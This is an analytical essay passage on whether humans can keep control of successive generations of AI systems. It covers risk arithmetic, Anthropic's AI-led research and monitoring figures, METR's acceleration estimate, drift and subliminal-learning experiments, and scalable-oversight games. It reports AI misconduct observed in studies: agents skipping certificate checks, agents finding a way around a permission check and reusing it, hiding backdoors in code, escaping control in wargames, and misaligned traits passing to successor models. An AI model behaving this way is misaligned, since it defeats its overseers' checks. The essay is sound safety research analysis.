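Shared flaws make backup checkers less useful within a generation. Across generations, they can make the chain safer than multiplying each generation's chance of success as if it were independent would suggest, but only if the flaws would have appeared early. Gillen describes a flaw that would appear late, in an AI that consults an imagined overseer only while the overseer knows more than it does. Early generations might carry almost no risk from this flaw, but the risk would jump once the systems knew more than people.

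### What would make the risk fall

The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term "existential security" for a state in which existential risk, the risk of destroying humanity's long-term potential, is low and stays low. He includes every such risk, from pandemics to AI. *What is existential security* quotes his calculation from *The Precipice* (2020). If the risk stayed at 1 per cent per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, 5 per cent of the time it has already survived. If people instead cut the risk by a tenth each century, from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent to 0.81 per cent and so on, humanity would have a 90.46 per cent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. Ord therefore recommends a strict "risk budget" for the whole future.

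The risk doesn't have to keep falling for ever if it is low enough and the future is finite. As *What is existential security* points out, a risk of 1 in 100 trillion a year would add up to only about 1 per cent over a trillion years.

Ord thinks it may be easier than it sounds to keep lowering the risk, because some safety work has lasting benefits. Research into the causes of catastrophe helps every later generation, and so do institutions that manage new dangers. The same effort each century could therefore lower the risk further each time. There may also be a limited number of new technologies to worry about.

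Knowledge could accumulate in the same way along a chain of AI systems. Each trustworthy system could also check the next one better than people can, though the systems being checked would be improving too. Having fewer laboratories would help, but only up to a point. If ten laboratories each add a risk of 0.1 per cent per generation, the total is about 1 per cent, and with only one laboratory it would be 0.1 per cent. The number can't fall below one without ending the chain, so something else would then have to keep lowering the risk.

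An authority can also survive for ever through a series of gambles if its expected losses don't exceed its expected gains. Suppose it controls 90 per cent of the world's computing power and loses control for good only if its share falls to zero. Suppose also that, whatever has happened so far, its expected share after each step is at least as large as its share before. Then it has at least a 90 per cent chance of surviving any number of steps. Its average share across all possible histories, weighted by their probability, never drops below 90 per cent. Because its share is zero in the histories where it has lost control and at most 100 per cent in the others, the chance that it survives must be at least 90 per cent. Keeping the gambles favourable is difficult, however, when the other players may be more intelligent.

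### Why the risk might stay high

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) challenges the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. He argues that people who think current risk is high can best defend this claim by relying on the "time of perils" hypothesis, the view that existential risk is high now but will soon drop to a very low level if humanity survives. He also argues that the evidence for this hypothesis is weak.

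The chance of survival depends heavily on how long the danger lasts. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces the same daily risk for a year. The first has a 64 per cent chance of surviving. The second has less than one chance in 10³⁵, so it hardly matters how safe life would be afterwards.

Thorstad considers three reasons to expect a steep fall in risk. One is that humanity will become wiser, for example by uniting. He replies that if a country with 5 per cent of the world's people acted for everyone, it would have at most twenty times as many lives to protect. Its reason to reduce risk would be stronger, but not nearly strong enough to produce the fall that the hypothesis needs.

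Another reason comes from an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so it makes sense to spend more on safety. Under certain conditions, this makes the risk fall exponentially towards zero, so the sum of the risks would be finite. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most of the risk from AI comes from technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too. A system for deflecting asteroids from Earth, for instance, could also direct one towards it. And governments may spend too little on safety because each would rather leave the cost to the others.

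The third reason is that people will settle other planets. Thorstad agrees that this would protect humanity against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but he doubts that a superintelligence able to take over the Earth would be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists".

He also points out that pessimists blame today's high risk on powerful new technology, and that future technology will be more powerful. Proponents of the regress argument can say the same about AI. If each system surpasses its checkers by a wider margin than the last one did, p(n) could rise. Competition could also keep p(n) level by leading developers to skip checks as fast as researchers improve them.

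Thorstad's doubts show that a steep fall in risk needs a better explanation than it usually gets, but they don't show that the risk will stay high. He also sets aside the possibility that AI will end the dangerous period, perhaps by putting civilisation under a single authority that can manage the risks. This possibility matters most to the regress argument, and it leads back to the question of whether anyone can make such an authority safe.

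### Zero risk and falling risk

A permanent solution and endless upkeep can produce exactly the same risks. Suppose the risk of losing control starts at 1 per cent and halves with every generation, so that the chance of keeping control forever is 98 per cent. If the risk halves because each system makes its successor safer without human help, people have very probably found a permanent solution. If it halves because people keep improving their checks, they are doing upkeep. The practical difference is that upkeep depends on people continuing to do it. If they stopped after twenty generations, the risk might climb back to 1 per cent.

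Yampolskiy demands more than this. His perpetual safety machine would need every p(n) to be zero. Even a system with a formal proof of safety doesn't meet that standard, because the proof could depend on a false model of the world. Ord calls zero risk "an impossible target" and thinks trying to reach it may be counterproductive.

Other demanding safety standards allow some risk. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) argued that, to be consistent with existing policy on radiation hazards, an experiment's risk of destroying the world should be no higher than about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. He also argued that there was a respectable case for a far lower limit once future lives were counted. At 10⁻¹⁵ a year, the total risk over a trillion years would be about 0.1 per cent.

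A ban on superintelligence would also fail a standard that rejects any plan with a risk above zero. When the host of The Great Simplification asked whether people could stop at simpler tools, Yampolskiy replied that "not doing things is very easy", but everyone would have to keep obeying the ban. If there were a 1 per cent chance each year that somebody would break it and build an uncontrollable system, the chance of getting through a century without such a system would be 37 per cent. Yampolskiy can still argue that a ban carries much less risk than building a superintelligence, which is a better argument for it than the demand for perfection.

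### Measuring the risk

A hundred safe generations would be modest evidence against a constant risk, but would barely help distinguish between the two patterns in which the risk shrinks. The chance of surviving that long is 37 per cent if the risk is always 1 per cent, 98 per cent if it starts at 1 per cent and halves each generation, and 95 per cent if it is 1 per cent divided by n in the nth generation.

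Longer records can be more useful. Ord points out in *The Precipice*, a Future of Life Institute interview about his book, that humans have survived about 2,000 centuries of natural risks, so those risks can't be very high. If they had been 1 per cent per century, the chance of surviving that long would have been about two in a billion. But AI systems become more capable over time, while the threat from asteroids doesn't grow each century, so a long record of controlling weaker systems may be little help in predicting whether we can control the next one.

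Researchers could learn more from failures that people catch and repair, since there will be more of them. They could plant known flaws in each new system, making them as hard to find as flaws the system might really have, and measure what share the checkers miss. If that share kept falling by a similar proportion with each generation, it would suggest that the risk was falling quickly too. If it levelled off or rose as the systems grew more capable, the chain would look more like the case of constant risk, or worse. Researchers should also record whether different checkers miss the same flaws, and how much human work each generation requires. The amount of work would help to distinguish upkeep from progress towards a permanent solution. Measuring drift between generations of current models would be a start. However, a real flaw that every checker missed would not appear in any of these figures.

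Extrapolating from such measurements would still be difficult. *On economics of a s i agents* describes a similar problem with AI agents that perform software and reasoning tasks. Ord suggested that an agent's risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, so an agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25 per cent chance on a two-hour task and about 6 per cent on a four-hour one. Hamilton's reanalysis found that the risk falls as the task goes on, and Ord now thinks this is probably right.

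Both models fit the available data about equally well, but they predict very different success rates for long tasks. Ord's original model gives the same agent about a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of finishing a hundred-hour task. Hamilton's model gives it between about 1 in 10¹⁹ and about 1 in 60,000, depending on which of his estimates is used for how quickly risk falls in the best AI systems. If the agent's risk falls as quickly as he estimates for humans, the chance is about 1 in 45. These are failures to finish a task, which are far less serious than losing control of a superintelligence. Even in Hamilton's model, though, the falling risks add up without limit, so the chance of failure would approach certainty as tasks got longer, even for an agent whose risk fell as quickly as a human's.

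## What AI systems that build AI systems show so far

AI systems already do much of the work of building other AI systems, so researchers now have short chains of successors to study. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development is done by its model Claude. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and Anthropic counts Claude as leading the work.

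Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic had its own models rate the work using Slack messages and other internal records. If those models overrate AI's contribution, the true share is lower. A constant bias wouldn't explain such a steep rise, but a change in how employees describe their work might explain some of it.

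People are still part of every step. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes another Anthropic report, which found that by August the agents under employees' direct control were working six times as many hours as the employees. But the agents spent around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input. Each new Claude is a successor only in a weak sense, because earlier models did much of the work but people could have stopped it at any point.

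### How fast the chain is moving

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed outside evidence on speed. After an 11-week investigation, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. Its main estimate, quoted in the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that scores on Anthropic's capability index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of it to AI.

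The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes other laboratories' models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further caveats from METR: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't easily resolve these doubts, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

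In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used its best internal model gave a much higher figure, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because individual gains don't translate directly into gains for the whole company. If AI made 55 per cent of a company's work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the company would work only about twice as fast. Something like this is happening at Anthropic, where human code review has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

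Some readers of the METR report think full automation is close. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts it less than a year away. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion and changed its mind several times about possible bottlenecks.

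### Whether the loop sustains itself

Progress can speed up for a while and then slow down as good ideas become harder to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines when AI could keep accelerating its own progress without more human researchers or more training compute, which the paper calls self-sustaining acceleration.

Their basic model concerns algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less compute to reach the same capability. Three numbers matter, each an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in one thing that results from a 1 per cent change in another:

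- **a** is the direct effect of present efficiency on the rate of new improvements, which is small if the easy improvements come first.
- **b** is the effect of AI capability on the rate of new improvements.
- **c** is the effect of efficiency on AI capability.

Acceleration sustains itself if

- a + b × c > 1.

Suppose, for illustration, that a is 0.4, b is 0.5 and c is 0.8. The total is 0.8, so growth gradually slows. If AI became more useful for research and b rose to 0.9, the total would be 1.12 and growth would speed up. The speed-up might not last, because b could fall again if the research ran short of human judgement or of compute for experiments.

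Cunningham and colleagues then made what they call a back-of-the-envelope estimate for current systems, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Using reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the gain per point has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. They say there is ample evidence that this gain has been rising.

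METR's later finding doesn't show that the loop has crossed the threshold. METR ruled out *faster* growth in compute as the cause of the acceleration, but the condition is about what would happen if compute and human labour stopped growing altogether. In the same model, full automation isn't enough for an intelligence explosion if each improvement makes the next one much harder, which qualifies I. J. Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

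The regress argument doesn't depend on AI development speeding up, but faster development makes control harder to maintain. If new generations of AI systems arrived twice as often, people would have half as long to check each one, unless developers waited.

### Drift over twenty rounds

The argument that one success carries over to every successor depends on whether systems stay safe as they improve. In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this with Qwen3-8B, a small language model. The model attempted 189 tasks, split equally among programming, mathematics and questions that test whether it repeats common falsehoods. After each attempt, it received a prompt based on an evaluation of its answer and tried again, for up to 20 rounds.

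They measured change with a Goal Drift Index, which compares each answer with the model's original one. The index is a weighted average of four numbers:

| Kind of drift | What it compares | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Meaning | 0.38 |
| Distributional | The statistical spread of recent answers | 0.29 |
| Structural | Length, layout and format | 0.21 |
| Lexical | Choice of words | 0.12 |

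Always comparing with the original answer is sensible, because twenty small changes could add up to a large one without any single round looking suspicious. A run stopped if the index passed 0.44, a threshold Sahoo and colleagues had set using a small trial in which people judged whether answers had drifted.

Quality rose by 18.3 per cent in programming and 16.8 per cent in mathematics, but only 3.8 per cent in truthfulness. Average drift was between 0.32 and 0.36 in all three areas. Drift increased in the early rounds and levelled off after three to five rounds. The model broke none of the explicit rules in programming or mathematics, such as the requirement to write valid code. In the truthfulness tasks it broke rules 170 times, and 91 of these violations were fabrications.

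The levelling off looks like Christiano's basin of attraction. Sahoo and colleagues show that in a simplified model, drift settles at a fixed level if each round passes on only a fraction of the drift it inherits. But drift would also level off if the AI model ran out of ways to improve its answers. It is also unsurprising that average drift stayed below the threshold, because any run that crossed it had to stop.

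It's also unclear how much the index reflects a model's goals. Replacing a wrong answer with a right one counts as drift, and doubling an answer's length gets the maximum score for that feature. But an answer whose meaning is unrelated to the original gets a semantic score of about 0.5, which adds only 0.19 to the index.

Sahoo and colleagues ran no comparison without safeguards, so they can't say how much the safeguards helped. They also give incompatible figures for how many tasks settled within 20 rounds, 91.5 per cent in one place and 27.5 per cent in another. The model only revised its answers and nobody trained a new one, so there was no successor that could inherit or lose anything in its parameters.

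They acknowledge that a system designed to evade the index might succeed, and that if the original model is misaligned, the index measures drift from the wrong starting point. They call their method necessary but insufficient for highly capable or deceptive systems.

### Flaws that successors inherit

Other experiments do involve inheritance. One example is the successors that kept writing insecure code, which Pu and colleagues take from work by Roesner and Kohno. In that system, one agent did the tasks, and a second could rewrite both the first agent and its own method of making improvements. Some tasks used self-signed security certificates, which normally cause a connection to fail. In response, the second agent added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks, which helped on those tasks but stayed in place for later ones.

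The flaw in that experiment was a written instruction, so an inspector could have found it. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* that a trait can also pass between models through data that seem unrelated to it. They gave a language model, the teacher, a liking for owls and had it produce sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain sequence of numbers and trained a second model, the student, on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it chose the owl more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent before training.

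Teacher models passed on harmful traits in the same way. Cloud and colleagues used a teacher that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code, and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output. The student still gave misaligned answers to about 10 per cent of open-ended questions, while students of ordinary teachers almost never did.

The effect appeared when the teacher and student started from the same underlying model, and usually disappeared when they didn't. A mathematical result in the paper helps to explain this. If a teacher has moved a small distance from a starting point it shares with a student, training the student to imitate it, even on unrelated material, moves the student's parameters in the same general direction. Training on the same numbers doesn't have this effect when the starting points differ.

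A laboratory could therefore block this route by training each successor from a new starting point, or by generating its data with an unrelated model. But developers often build a successor by further training an existing model, in which case checking the training data is not enough. The experiments tested simple traits over a single step from teacher to student, and nobody knows whether a complicated goal would survive many such steps. Good traits could pass to a successor by the same route as bad ones, though developers would need a reliable way to confirm that nothing else had come with them.

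Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* that removing the original source of a problem may not remove effects that later systems have already absorbed. They add that similar failures in several descendants don't prove inheritance, because each may have encountered the same cause separately. To tell inheritance from separate exposure, researchers have to trace where each system's data and components came from and test the descendants independently.

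### When the overseer is weaker

Theorems about undecidable questions can't tell us how often a limited overseer would fail in practice. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate this by having language models of different strengths compete in four games:

- **Mafia:** players try to identify the one who is hiding a hostile role.
- **Debate:** an honest and a dishonest debater try to convince a judge.
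- **Backdoor Code:** one model hides a flaw in a program and another tries to find it.
- **Wargames:** one side tries to escape control in a simulated conflict and the other tries to prevent it.

The researchers gave the models Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. A player rated 400 above an opponent should score about ten times as many points as that opponent in a long match. For each game, the researchers worked out how a model's skill at overseeing or evading oversight depends on its general ability. This skill typically rises with general ability over some range and is flat at both ends, where the model is either too weak to play or too good for extra ability to help.

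They then considered a ladder of overseers. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, and if that succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Small steps make each stage easier, but every stage has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, as in the survival formula.

A simplified example shows why adding oversight steps eventually stops helping. Suppose people want to oversee a system 400 points above their most trusted model, in a game that gives the overseer a 400-point advantage.

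| Stages | Gap at each stage | Success at each stage | Success overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 100 | 85% | 52% |

If the game gave neither side an advantage, a single stage would succeed about 9 per cent of the time and two stages about 6 per cent, so the ladder would lower the chance of success.

Engels and colleagues calculated that, in their own games, oversight across a general gap of 400 points would succeed 51.7 per cent of the time in Debate, 13.5 per cent in Mafia, 10.0 per cent in Backdoor Code and 9.4 per cent in Wargames. These rates, which fell further for stronger systems, are very low for a safeguard meant to prevent a catastrophe.

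These calculations don't translate directly into a per-generation risk, however. The stronger model in each game was trying to win, whereas a well-meaning superintelligence would not be trying to defeat its overseers. A laboratory can also inspect a model's internal workings, repeat its tests or delay the next step until the gap is smaller. The calculations are most relevant to a laboratory that doesn't know whether its model is trustworthy and relies on a weaker model to find out.

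Anthropic already uses AI to monitor AI on a large scale. About 30,000 agents were running on its main internal platform at any one time in August. A monitor screened every action in advance and blocked about one in 47,000 of their decisions, or roughly 21,000 out of a billion that month. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reached a human, as Mint reports. These figures cover what the monitors caught, and estimating how much they missed would require planted violations or some other test.

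### AI as a safety researcher

If safety work has to keep pace with faster development, AI will probably have to do much of it. In an April 2026 demonstration, nine Claude agents working on a safety research problem recovered 97 per cent of a performance gap, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers, according to The Next Web.

This is encouraging for Carlsmith's hope that each safe system can help with the next. But the agents had a number to work towards, the share of a gap that their method recovered, which researchers can calculate only if they know the score at each end. Much of the work of making a superintelligence safe has no such number, because the main difficulty is finding out what could go wrong. An agent that was excellent at raising a known score could still miss the flaw that worries Gillen, in which an AI stops consulting its imagined overseer, or introduce a flaw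 of its own that the score didn't measure.

The demonstration also doesn't show that laboratories will use AI in this way. In a sample week in July, safety work took up about 6 per cent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research, and about 12 per cent of the portion used for research that AI itself carried out. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that these figures are conservative, because Anthropic classed work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. Even so, most of the extra research that AI makes possible at Anthropic goes into making models more capable, and each more capable model needs new safety work.

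### What nobody has measured

Both 2026 surveys of recursive self-improvement find a lack of evidence about long sequences of changes. Gong and colleagues leave open whether protections that work at one point survive a long series of different kinds of update. They describe two coding agents that discover the same way around a permission check. One uses it once and keeps no record. The other stores it as a reusable skill, gets a high score for it and applies it to later tasks. A model trained on those tasks may learn the same shortcut. A test of a single version could find the same fault in both agents but miss that the second could pass it on to its successors.

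Improving a system can also make it less safe without anyone intending it. Pu and colleagues cite studies in which this happened through harmless further training or accumulated experience. They also find that tests of systems that revise and reuse their own methods of improvement mainly measure gains in capability. The same tests less often check whether the systems still follow their rules and whether people can still intervene successfully. A system could therefore improve a great deal in these tests with almost no evidence that it stays safe.

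Pu and colleagues recommend testing a new method of improvement by continuing the same system twice, once with the old method and once with the new one, on equal budgets. If the version with the new method becomes more capable but breaks more rules, researchers have better reason to blame the method than if they had followed one system alone. The comparison would need to run for many generations, because a short safe record is weak evidence against a small constant risk.

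### Which positions the findings favour

All this evidence comes from systems that people can still stop, and none of those systems is a superintelligence. Even the stronger findings therefore support a position only about the next few generations of AI systems.

| Finding | Position it favours | How strongly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research, but none of the work is fully autonomous. | The chain can be stopped. | Moderately for now, because every step still needs people. The support weakens as that need falls. |
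| METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed. | Control is never finished. | Weakly. It makes further successors more likely and leaves less time for checks, but doesn't show that the checks fail. |
| Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop does not yet sustain itself. | Safety is upkeep. | Weakly. It suggests that people have more time, but the estimate is rough and the loop is strengthening. |
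| Drift levelled off in SAHOO. | One success carries over. | Very weakly, because no model trained a successor and there was no comparison without safeguards. |
| Successors inherited an insecure instruction, and students picked up traits from unrelated data. | Control is never finished. | Moderately against relying on inspection of the data alone. Good traits may also pass on, which gives slight support to the view that one success carries over. |
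| Weaker overseers usually lost in three of the four games that Engels and colleagues studied. | Control is never finished. | Moderately where the gap is wide and the stronger system is hostile, and weakly otherwise. |
| Claude agents outperformed two researchers on a safety problem. | Safety is upkeep. | Weakly, because the problem had a clear score. |
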